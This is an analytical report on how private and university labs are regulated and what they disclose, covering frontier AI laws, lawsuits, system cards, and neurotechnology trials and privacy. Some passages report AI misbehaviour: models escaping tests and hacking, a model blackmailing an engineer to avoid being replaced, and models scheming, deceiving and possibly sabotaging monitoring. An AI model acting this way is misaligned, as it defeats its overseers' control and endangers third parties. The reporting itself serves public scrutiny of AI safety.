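A hypothetical company trains a model for six months, tests it for two, uses it for three to write its own software, and then sells access to it. Under SB 53, the company becomes a frontier developer as soon as training starts. From then on, it may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the law protects safety staff who report a danger. If the company is large, its framework must also cover theft of the unreleased model. The public report on the model is not due until deployment, when the company starts selling access after 11 months. The law defines deployment as giving the model to a third party for use, and excludes handing it over mainly for development or evaluation.

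By month 11 the model could already have done harm. Someone could have stolen it in month seven, or it could have broken out of a test, as OpenAI's models did. Engineers could have given it access to the company's code and security systems in month nine. Officials might receive a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, but other developers and the public would have no report to examine. If the company decided the model was too dangerous to sell and kept using it privately, it would never have to publish one.

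There are good reasons to require a full public report only when a company releases a model. Release is easy to observe, and waiting for it avoids paperwork for the many models that companies abandon. Developers also know much more about a finished model than about one they have barely begun to train. A rule that applied to every experiment would burden small teams most, including those at universities. These reasons don't justify waiting until release to warn a regulator about a model that can already attack other people's computers.

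Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk. According to the Act's recitals, developers plan their computing well ahead and can know this before training ends. Officials may therefore hear about a model months before customers do. It is less certain whether they can require anything at that stage, because the Act exempts development before a model reaches the market.

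The EU also comes closest to real oversight. Once a model is on the market, the Commission can require its provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. The three state acts give regulators no comparable power over an unsafe model. State officials receive documents and seek penalties for missing, late or false ones. New York and Illinois can also fine a large developer for operating without a current registration, but registration requires paperwork and fees, not safety tests.

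SB 53 also stops cities and counties from writing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois has a similar ban. San Francisco could no longer regulate its AI labs the way Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated its DNA labs in 1977.

### Which promises are binding

On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord at the White House. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes a statement of principles that will voluntarily hold the companies to "robust internal controls". News reports on the text also mention an outside auditor and a board committee. A company that adopted all of it might well become safer, but the accord creates no legal penalty for ignoring it, and nobody could take a company to court merely for breaking it.

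The leading companies also publish their own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These began as voluntary, but SB 53 made them partly binding by allowing fines of up to $1 million for large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks. New York will have the same rule in January, and Illinois will have it in 2028, when its framework requirement starts.

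The company still decides what to promise. It can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic loosened an earlier promise to pause, and the law did not prevent it. Companies also have a reason to write vaguely to avoid fines, since a promise to test "where appropriate" is hard to break. But the laws make quiet changes risky, and they give staff who want to follow the framework a legal argument to use with colleagues who are in a hurry.

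California could fine a company with $10 billion in annual revenue at most $1 million for one violation, or 0.01% of its revenue. The EU could fine the same company $300 million. Bad publicity and legal costs probably matter more to a large company than California's penalty does.

Voluntary promises can also become enforceable through consumer law. A company that advertises safeguards it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers, even if no law required the safeguards. Most enforcement against AI companies has so far relied on general laws like this.

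### Enforcement so far

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking California's Unfair Competition Law. States have also used public nuisance, a very old legal idea, against polluters and opioid companies.

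California Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That would be a far more serious penalty than SB 53 allows, which may explain why he chose these claims. He also complains that OpenAI's "lack of transparency" hides the extent of the problem. If that is right, 11 months of SB 53 had not given him the information he wanted. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that the lawsuit singles OpenAI out. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published about the attack.

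The allegations have not been tested at trial. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* points out that an earlier subpoena from Bonta's office did not mean investigators had found a violation. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone further and asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing to do frontier work without third-party oversight. If a judge grants it, the court would supply a power to stop work that legislators did not include.

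No penalty under SB 53 appears to be public. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework and said the wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a rule that the regulated company wrote.

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Such an inquiry can end without charges. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Its power to demand internal documents that no state AI law would make a company produce may be more useful in practice. The FTC has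 little authority over genuine nonprofits, so this area of law covers companies more fully than universities.

Congress could still override the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety legislation, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. A bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general has asked Congress to regulate large AI developers instead, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

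The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models only since August 2026. It is too early to tell how readily it will use this power, and higher maximum fines do not guarantee stricter enforcement.

### How much companies disclose in practice

Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, according to Stanford HAI. Leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also withhold the parameter counts and training-data sizes of their newest models. They used to publish more. OpenAI, for example, published both figures for GPT-3 in 2020 but neither for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety.

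For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities give each company a point for every indicator it satisfies, out of 100. The indicators cover what goes into a model (data, labour and computing), the model itself, and what happens after its release. In the 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 the year before. The companies were particularly secretive about training data, computing and their models' effects on society.

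IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 31 and 46. The researchers suggest that these five do enough to avoid embarrassment but have little reason to lead.

Some of the fall in the average is due to changes in the index. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which scored poorly. But Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18, and these drops seem too large to be explained entirely by the new indicators.

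A high score does not mean that a company's models are safe. IBM can be open partly because its models are less capable than the leading ones, so competitors and criminals would gain less from its secrets. Test results, security failures and evidence of how people use a model are probably the most useful disclosures for judging risk, and a company can publish much of that without giving the model away. The low scores for disclosing effects after release are therefore more worrying than the missing code.

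### What system cards are worth

Most of the public evidence about frontier risks appears in system cards, the reports developers publish on their own models' capabilities, tests and safeguards. A system card can run to hundreds of pages and typically reports whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It often also reports whether the model deceives users or resists instructions. SB 53 lets a company use its system card as the report it must release with a new model.

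Companies do publish unflattering results about their own models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, described a test in which the model read that engineers planned to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. The model frequently tried to blackmail that engineer. The card also disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic said it had reduced the problem before release. Few university papers that introduce a new AI model report similar tests. Most academic models are too weak to need them, but a university team may also lack the staff, the computing power or any obligation to run them.

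The developer of a frontier model chooses the tests, runs most of them, decides what result would be alarming and writes the model card that reports them. It usually publishes the card on the day of release, too late for outside criticism to affect the decision to release. Readers can't repeat an experiment on an early version that no longer exists, or see the tests that the company left out. Outside evaluators help, but they generally depend on the company for access and often have little time. An academic paper may disclose less about danger, but other researchers can often rerun its experiments, especially when the model and code are public.

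Companies also sometimes published voluntary model cards after releasing the model. In 2025, Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks after making the model available, and xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish its card until August. Under SB 53, a large developer now risks a fine if it releases a new frontier model in California without a report, or if it makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk in that report. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, so an honest mistake in a safety test should not bring a penalty.

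A system card from 2026 is somewhat more trustworthy than one from 2024, because the company now has something to lose by lying. But the company can still be selective about what it tests. If it never tests whether its model can sabotage its own monitoring, it can truthfully publish a card that doesn't mention sabotage, unless its framework promised such a test. Starting in 2028, Illinois' auditors will be able to check whether the company kept its promises.

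## Regulation and disclosure for neurotechnology companies

In the United States, nobody may put an experimental implant in a person's brain without the FDA's permission. According to *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a Government Accountability Office assessment for Congress, the FDA oversees every implanted brain-computer interface because such a device alters the body's structure and function. Because the FDA's authority comes from the product, Neuralink, which has investors, and BrainGate, which has grants, need the same permission. An implant that someone also uses to play video games may still fall under the FDA's authority.

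The FDA keeps most of what it learns about a device confidential, especially in the device's early years. Headsets that read brain signals from outside the skull often receive no FDA oversight, and the main concern with them is what companies do with the data.

### The FDA's route for an implant

The FDA generally puts brain implants in its highest-risk class. A company that wants to test one applies for an investigational device exemption, which lifts the usual ban on shipping an unapproved device. Despite its name, the exemption brings close supervision. The application describes the device, how the company makes it, the laboratory and animal tests, the trial plan and the consent form. The FDA has 30 days to object.

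Reuters reported in March 2023 that the FDA had rejected Neuralink's application for human trials a year earlier. The agency was concerned about the implant's lithium battery, the chance that its wires would move within the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging tissue. The public learned of the rejection only because current and former employees talked to reporters.

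An IRB must also approve the trial, and each participant must give informed consent. The board can belong to the hospital or to a company that reviews trials for a fee. A commercial board has an obvious reason to keep its customers happy, though only one of the five boards that reviewed Synchron's US trial was commercial, according to *Motor activity in gamma and high gamma bands recorded with a Stentrode*. The other four belonged to a hospital and three universities.

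| Step | What the FDA sees | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for a human trial | Design, manufacturing, earlier tests and the trial plan | Nothing, unless the company announces it |
| IRB approval and consent | The consent form; the board's records, if it inspects them | Usually nothing, though participants get the consent form |
| Early feasibility study | Yearly progress reports, and prompt reports of unexpected serious harm | What the company chooses to release |
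| Pivotal trial | The same kinds of report, for more participants | A registry entry and results, though both can come late |
| Marketing approval | The full evidence on safety and effectiveness | A detailed summary, if the FDA approves the device |
| Sale | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Most of those reports, in a searchable database |

The FDA accepts less evidence before an early feasibility study than before a larger trial, partly because some questions can't be answered until a person uses the device. If an unexpected effect seriously harms a participant, the company must investigate and report it to the FDA within 10 working days of hearing about it. The company also needs the FDA's permission to run a pivotal trial and, later, to sell the device.

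The FDA's rules forbid it to reveal that an application for a trial exists until the company has done so. When Neuralink announced in May 2023 that it had permission for a human trial, the FDA said only that it "acknowledges and understands" what the company had announced, according to STAT's *Neuralink can now study its brain implant in humans* (2023). The rules protect trade secrets, and without them companies might tell the agency less. They also let a company largely control when the public hears about a trial and what it hears.

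### Neuralink's first trial

On 29 January 2024, Elon Musk posted on X that Neuralink's first human participant had received an implant the day before and was recovering well. The company did not name the hospital, or say how many people would take part or when the trial would end. Taylor (2024), in *Want details on Elon Musk's brain implant trial?*, explains that it didn't have to, because early feasibility studies are exempt from registration on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public database of trials. The FDA reported approving around 40 such studies in 2022, so the exemption is in general use.

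In March, a livestream introduced the participant, Noland Arbaugh, who played chess by moving a cursor with his thoughts. He said there had been some issues but did not describe them. The Barrow Neurological Institute in Phoenix identified itself as the trial's first site on 12 April, more than ten weeks after the operation, in its *PRIME Study Site Announcement* (2024).

By then the implant had partly failed. In Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip*, Arbaugh says that he lost much of his control over the cursor about a month after surgery, and that Neuralink told him 85% of the threads carrying the implant's electrodes had moved out of position. Neuralink disclosed the problem on 8 May in a blog post mostly about his progress. Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient's brain implant is partially 'retracted'* notes that the post gave the problem a single paragraph.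 Neuralink also reported that software changes had more than restored his performance.

The company registered the study in late May 2024, about four months after the operation. A trial without the exemption must be registered within 21 days of enrolling its first participant. Quartz reported that, according to the entry, the company planned to enrol three participants and track harms for up to 72 months after implantation, and expected the study to run until 2031. By January 2026 the planned number of participants had risen to 15, according to a copy of the entry in DecenTrialz's *Precise Robotically IMplanted Brain-Computer InterfacE*.

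### Was the secrecy wrong?

Soon after Musk's announcement, the American bioethicists Arthur Caplan and Jonathan Moreno accepted in The Hastings Center's *The Neuralink Patient Behind the Musk* that Neuralink was legally "in the clear", but argued that it still had a moral duty to be open. People with severe paralysis might take false hope from a two-sentence post. Nobody outside the company knew how surgeons would remove the device if something went wrong, or which independent scientists had judged it ready for people. Their main objection was that all the information came from the person who was paying for the experiment and stood to gain if it succeeded.

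Synchron is evidence that a company can be more open. It registered its early feasibility study of six patients even though it had the same exemption. Its chief executive, Tom Oxley, told Taylor the company had published more than 25 papers in ten years. Victor Krauthamer, a former FDA official who reviewed applications for brain-implant trials, thought registering a study could increase public confidence in a company's safeguards.

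Early registration would have told outsiders where the trial was, how many people might take part and which harms the company would look for. It would not have revealed the loose threads, since an entry describes the plan for a trial and doesn't report each setback. The delay in reporting the fault was probably more serious than the lack of early registration, because other teams were designing flexible electrodes and people with paralysis were deciding whether to volunteer.

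Neuralink published the problem before it operated on anyone else, so the delay did not mislead a second participant. The FDA and the review board should have known much more than the public did. The law requires reports of serious unexpected harm, but the FDA relies on the company to notice a problem and classify it honestly. Experts slightly overstated this reliance when they told Taylor that the agency generally depends on companies to disclose problems voluntarily.

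### What Neuralink has published since

In October 2025 Michael Lawton, the hospital executive who runs Barrow, revealed that Neuralink had sent a paper on its first three participants to the New England Journal of Medicine, according to The Debrief's *Neuralink Submits First Human Clinical Data for Peer Review*. There was still no sign of a published version in December 2026, when the company had more than 30 participants. Journals can take many months over a paper, so this one may yet appear.

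Neuralink published a description of its system, tested in rats, in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in 2019, so the paper that The Debrief described as potentially the company's first in a peer-reviewed journal would not be its first. Neuralink does not seem to have published a peer-reviewed account of its results in people. Leading medical journals usually require researchers to register a trial before the first participant enrols, so Neuralink's late registration may have made publication harder, though editors can make exceptions.

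Neuralink has released a good deal of information itself. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a French summary of the company's announcements, reports its claims that some participants have typed up to 40 words a minute and that the signal improved in 18 of the 20 people who followed Arbaugh. The company also claims no serious device-related adverse events. Trial rules generally reserve "serious" for events that threaten a participant's health, so an implant could lose most of its signal without adding to that count. Without a full table of events, outsiders can't tell what the claim leaves out.

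Other implant companies have published more than Neuralink. Precision Neuroscience (2025) says it reported on its first five patients in Nature Biomedical Engineering, although surgeons placed the device only temporarily, during operations the patients needed anyway. Florian Solzbacher, a co-founder of Blackrock Neurotech, told The Debrief that university partners had published data on its implants over nearly 20 years. Neuralink therefore looks unusually closed for an implant company, so its record is weak evidence about private implant labs in general.

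### What the pivotal trial must disclose

The exemption for small feasibility trials probably does not cover LINK, Neuralink's pivotal trial. The company must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and must normally submit results within a year of collecting the main data. It can postpone the results for roughly another two years while it seeks its first approval. Fines for missing these deadlines can exceed $10,000 a day, but the government has rarely imposed them.

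The law also makes an exception for devices the FDA has never approved or cleared. The government withholds the trial's registry entry from the public until the FDA approves or clears the device, unless the company agrees to earlier release. Congress wanted to protect new designs from competitors. A company could therefore register a pivotal trial on time without the public seeing the entry for years. Neuralink would gain little from this option because it has already announced the trial, and a public entry makes it easier to recruit participants.

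Approval would bring far more disclosure than any earlier step. The FDA publishes a summary of the safety and effectiveness data behind each device it approves in this class, including the harms in the main trials. It publishes no such summary if it refuses approval or the company abandons the device, so the public learns most about the implants that succeed.

### Headsets and wellness claims

Companies sell headbands, headphones and caps that record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). The FDA regulates these products when companies sell them to treat a medical condition. In April 2021, it authorised a system that combines an EEG headset with a robotic glove to help stroke survivors regain the use of a hand. A company can sell a similar headset for concentration or meditation without that review, because the FDA does not focus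 on low-risk products that only promote a healthy lifestyle. Some experts told GAO that this hands-off approach should not extend to headsets that control another device, but how closely anyone checks a product often depends on how the company words its claims.

A consumer headset is much less likely than an implant to injure someone, but it may not work. Consumer headsets tend to have fewer sensors than research models, and some researchers attribute their supposed benefits to a placebo effect. Poor measurement would make today's recordings less revealing, but a company can keep them and reanalyse them with better software.

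*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes AI models that learn general patterns from large collections of brain recordings. During training, developers hide part of a recording and have the model predict it from the rest. The trained model can learn a new task, such as detecting a disease, from a few labelled examples. Some of the recordings come from commercial devices, and the headband company Muse has begun to build such models into its products. A customer who used a device for help with sleep may not have expected the recordings to be useful for diagnosis.

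### The gap in health-privacy law

The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers health insurers, most health-care providers, certain processors of health data, and the businesses that handle data for them. Because coverage depends on who holds the information, a company that sells brain-recording headbands directly to consumers usually falls outside the law, however intimate the recordings are.

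GAO gives the example of a child with a speech impairment who uses a wearable brain-computer interface. HIPAA protects the records that the child's speech therapist keeps. If the child plays games with the same device at home, the games' user agreement and general consumer law govern that data instead. Even in a hospital trial, a participant may sign a form that lets the company receive medical information, and HIPAA may not protect the company's copy.

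The FTC can use its consumer-protection powers against headset companies, but a company is harder to accuse of deception if it discloses, somewhere in a long policy, that it shares brain data. Experts told GAO that user agreements for BCIs can be unclear or even predatory, and that it is often uncertain who has access to the data.

In its 2024 report *Safeguarding Brain Data*, the Neurorights Foundation, a group that campaigns for legal protection of brain data, reviewed the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 neurotechnology companies whose products consumers could buy. Twenty-nine of the companies appeared to have access to users' brain data with no meaningful limits. Almost two-thirds could share data with third parties in some circumstances. Just over half explicitly let customers withdraw consent to the use of their data, and 14 let them delete it.

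The Foundation examined what companies' policies allow, which may be more than the companies actually do. Lawyers often write policies broadly to cover future products. The Foundation also had a campaign to support, and it did not compare these companies with universities or ordinary fitness-tracker companies. Still, 29 out of 30 is striking, and customers have little information besides the policy. The sample consisted of consumer products, so the result is weak evidence about implant trials.

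### New laws on neural data

At least four states have added neural data to their privacy laws, but the laws differ enough that a recording protected in one state can be unprotected in another.

| State | In force | What it covers | Main protection or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Data from the nervous system that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone | Requires consent, but may miss data used only to judge mood or attention |
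| California | January 2025 | Measurements of the brain, spinal cord or nerves, but not inferences from other data | Lets people limit some uses; applies mainly to larger businesses and data sellers |
| Montana | October 2025 | Data from consumer neurotechnology, as part of a genetic-privacy law | Requires consent to collect and share it |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Measurements of the brain and spinal cord only | Requires consent, but leaves out signals from other nerves |

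Data from a wristband that reads the nerves controlling a hand could fall under California's definition of neural data but not Connecticut's. These laws focus on consumer products and largely exempt data from clinical trials that follow federal research rules.

In September 2025, three Democratic senators, Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data (MIND) Act. It would direct the FTC to study how companies collect and use neural data, identify gaps in the law and recommend a framework. It would not itself give anyone the right to delete a recording, and Congress does not appear to have passed it. A study could produce better definitions than the states' hurried and inconsistent ones, but companies would keep collecting data in the meantime.

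UNESCO adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and to require informed consent. It also advises against non-medical use by children and warns about employers who monitor workers' brains. The recommendation covers both public and private developers, which avoids the gaps in US law, but it is not legally binding. The United States, where many of the leading companies are based, announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

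Other countries already have enforceable rules. The European Union's general data-protection law gives health data special protection whether a hospital or a headset company holds it. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023, after former senator Guido Girardi sued the headset company Emotiv for storing his brain data, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete it.

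### The same checks on a university trial

University implant trials go through the same FDA process as company trials. BrainGate's current trial has an investigational device exemption and approval from the review boards at Mass General Brigham and the University of California, Davis, according to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. An academic investigator takes on the legal duties a company would have in its own trial. The BrainGate trial is also on the public register, as is a joint trial by the universities of Pittsburgh and Chicago described in *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation*.

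Disclosure differs between universities and companies mainly because of funding and academic habit. NIH requires researchers it funds to register their trials and post the results, even for small feasibility studies. If Neuralink had paid for its first trial with an NIH grant, it would have had to register the trial. Academics also need publications for their careers, while a company can raise money with a video.

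Universities don't always register trials or submit results on time. GAO reports that 16% to 18% of NIH-funded trials were registered late in fiscal years 2019 to 2022. Government inspectors found that results were submitted on time for only about half of the trials in 2019 and 2020, and blamed weak enforcement by NIH. These figures cover trials of every kind, so the record for brain implants could be better or worse.

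A research group can publish often without answering the main safety question. Both university papers above state that they do not report the trial's clinical outcomes. They describe what scientists discovered while a few participants used their implants. BrainGate did not publish an overall safety report until 2023, 19 years after its first implant. The report covered 14 people and counted 68 harmful events related to the device, six of them serious. The most common was skin irritation where the cable left the scalp, and no one died or needed the device removed because of a safety problem. Neuralink has not published a safety report of this kind.

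Company trials often take place inside universities. Besides the hospitals in London and Michigan, Neuralink uses the University of Miami, according to the university's *Paralyzed Veteran Surgically Implanted with Neuralink Device*, and Paradromics uses the University of California, Davis, and Massachusetts General Hospital. A participant at such a site may have the same surgeon and review board as someone in an academic trial, but the company controls most of the data and announcements.

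### When the trial ends or the company fails

A participant who depends on an implant to speak may lose it because a grant or a company has run out of money. Experts told GAO that no mechanism or enforcement body ensures care for participants if whoever runs the trial stops supporting the device. FDA rules require that participants in risky research be told beforehand whether treatment would be available if the research injured them. They do not require the sponsor to provide that treatment or to maintain a working device.

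Leaving an implant in place after it stops working can prevent a person from having some MRI scans. Removing it requires more surgery and can leave scars. Changes to the brain's surface can also make a former participant ineligible for the next trial, so they may miss out on a better device that the first trial helped to develop.

Companies have abandoned implant patients during trials and after approval. NeuroVista, which tested an implant that warned of epileptic seizures, ran out of money in 2013, and surgeons removed the device from an Australian woman who badly wanted to keep it. Second Sight sold an artificial retina with the FDA's authorisation, then stopped supporting it. More than 350 people worldwide had received one, and some could no longer get repairs.

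Participants in university trials can also lose the use of their implants. Ian Burkhart regained some use of his hand in a trial by Ohio State University and the nonprofit Battelle. He had the implant removed in 2021 because of an infection, when money for the research was already running short. GAO describes other participants who lost a working device because nobody would pay for it after the trial, or who could use it only in the laboratory. Unlike many start-ups, a university hospital will probably still exist in 20 years. But it may have no budget for spare parts once the grant ends, and it often depends on a company to make them.

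Long follow-up periods offer some protection. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* promises to follow its first participant for six years, about as long as Neuralink plans to track harms. This does not commit the company to keeping the device working, and either commitment would offer little protection if the company went bankrupt before the six years ended.

GAO suggests that trial sponsors could put money in escrow for care after the trial, and that common technical standards could let one company service another's device. Escrow seems more useful in the near term, since standards will help only if a second company wants the work. Escrow would burden university teams with fixed grants unless funders paid for it. For any trial, the money is easiest to secure before the first operation, when the FDA and the review board can still refuse approval, but current US rules do not require them to ask whether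 it has been set aside.

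## The argument that private labs pose the greater risk

The case against private labs is mainly about AI companies, and most critics argue only part of it at a time. In full, it runs like this:

1. Private labs develop the most hazardous capability.
2. Competition and investors reward these labs for speed more than for caution.
3. Secrecy delays the discovery of their errors.
4. Nobody outside the labs can reliably stop the work.
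5. Private labs therefore contribute more risk than university labs do.

Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, has made the arguments about capability and speed. In Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, soon after ChatGPT's release, he said that modern AI needs data, computing power and engineers that are "only really possessed within the tech sector". He told a committee of British MPs that the big technology firms were "willing to throw away some of the safeguards" to compete.

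The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that companies published most of their research until perhaps five years ago, which helped outsiders check their systems for safety. Now, he said, they "don't release very much information at all" and "there's no independent oversight that is mandated", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

Some people who have worked in the industry are at least as worried. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the probability that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10% (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). But neither man was comparing companies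 with universities, and the argument that private labs pose the greater risk needs that comparison.

### Where the hazard is

Companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models, so the claim about hazard holds for AI if hazard rises with capability. Brookings explains that basic and applied research overlap in AI, so companies do more than turn university discoveries into products. Google's researchers invented the transformer as basic research, and companies put it into their models almost at once. A new and poorly understood method can therefore appear first inside a company that can deploy it within months.

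Universities and companies both do leading work in neurotechnology. An implant mostly endangers the person who has it, so no implant trial could do harm on the scale of an epidemic. Companies, not universities, sell consumer headsets, which are much safer for the body than implants but could expose the brain data of far more people.

The claim that private labs pose the greater risk is mostly false for biology, because governments and universities probably do most of the work on dangerous pathogens. AI may be changing this. Anthropic told investors that bad actors could use its models to develop weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company that keeps no pathogens can still contribute to a biological hazard if its model gives expert advice to someone who has them.

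### What investors reward

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. A prospectus is useful evidence about incentives because investors can sue a company that misleads them. In a draft that Wang and Soni describe, Anthropic said that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It described safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety.

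Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But it had also agreed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and could not cancel most of those contracts. A company with such bills cannot let its sales fall behind for long, whatever its leaders think about safety. David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the University of Pennsylvania, told CBS News that Anthropic was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI".

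Anthropic also told investors that the market will reward safe and reliable systems. This claim has some support. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports estimates of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion for the company's value at listing, so a reputation for caution evidently doesn't deter investors. But they may be paying for the capable models and merely tolerating the caution.

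Another reply is that carelessness is expensive. People harmed by a model can sue its developer. In a filing, Anthropic also warned investors that a safety incident could damage its reputation or lead regulators to intervene, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. These are reasons for care, but the same filing warns that an incident involving *any* company's frontier AI could turn the public against the whole industry. A careless company therefore bears only part of the damage it causes, and careful companies bear some of the rest. This gives careful companies a commercial reason to want rules that bind their rivals.

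The threat of a lawsuit may make a company more careful but also more secretive. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* argues that companies keep detailed logs from researchers partly because the logs could help someone sue by revealing bias, privacy leaks or manipulation.

Implant companies also have impatient investors and founders. In December 2022, Reuters reported that Neuralink employees blamed Elon Musk's demands for speed for botched animal experiments. The US Department of Agriculture later found no breach of its animal-research rules beyond one that the company had already reported. But an implant company gains little from rushing if the FDA then refuses to allow a human trial, as it did with Neuralink earlier in 2022. Since an implant that injures its first users is unlikely to reach the market, investors have good reason to want a safe one. They have less reason to care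 about the privacy of brain data, which a company might be able to sell.

Investors hardly reward speed in dangerous gain-of-function research, because it produces little to sell. The argument about incentives is stronger for companies that make DNA. Screening customers and orders costs money, and a supplier that skips it can charge less.

### What companies choose to study

If commercial pressure distorts research, some of the distortion should show up in what companies publish. *Real-World Gaps*, by Ilan Strauss and three colleagues, compares the generative AI research of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with that of six leading US universities. The team collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025, searched the titles and abstracts for words such as "safety" and "bias", and had an OpenAI model check the matches. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability,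 795 from universities and 383 from companies. The model sorted them into eight categories, including alignment, which means making an AI system behave as people intend. When a paper had authors at several institutions, the team credited each institution in proportion to its share of the authors.

The results give the companies' defenders one of their better arguments. Papers on safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this research than any of the six universities did.

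The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing, most of it before release. They published only 67 papers on areas the team considered high-risk, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, while the universities published 217. The universities wrote a little over twice as many papers overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation and about six times as many on medicine. The companies nearly matched them on accuracy, with 24 papers to 28. This pattern fits a commercial explanation, because customers quickly notice when a chatbot invents facts but may never notice when it helps someone else spread falsehoods. Neither group's papers on behavioural risks covered addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them.

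How worrying these results are depends on which harms one fears. Strauss and his colleagues criticise the companies for studying speculative disasters while neglecting harms that have already reached the courts. Someone who mainly fears an AI catastrophe would want companies to work on alignment and pre-release testing, and might find the same results reassuring. The study provides decent evidence that companies neglect everyday harms, but hardly any that they neglect catastrophic ones.

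The counts are also rough. A keyword search misses papers that use different words, and the model classified each paper from its title and abstract alone. The team did not search Meta's website, left out system cards, and appears to have missed an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations, so it probably underestimated the companies' influence. More fundamentally, companies release safety research more readily than research that would help a competitor, so the 16% figure may greatly overstate the share of their effort that goes into safety.

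### Safety's share of the computing

Figures for computing power avoid that problem, because a company can count the chips it uses for work it never publishes. Anthropic released such a figure in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in one July week, safety work received roughly 6% of the company's research computing, and 12% of the computing used for research that AI itself carried out.

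The 6% figure depends on how Anthropic labelled the work. When a project advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability, so it calls the figure conservative. Anthropic also cautions that some safety research relies more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. But labels can also overstate safety work, because research that a company files under safety can make its models more capable. The figure covers one week at one company, which chose the week and applied the labels itself. Anthropic did not tell investors how much money it spends on safety research.

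Still, the 6% share looks low compared with what people in the field have asked for or promised. The economist Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had already secured to keeping superintelligent AI under control. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These figures measure slightly different things, but 6% is far below both.

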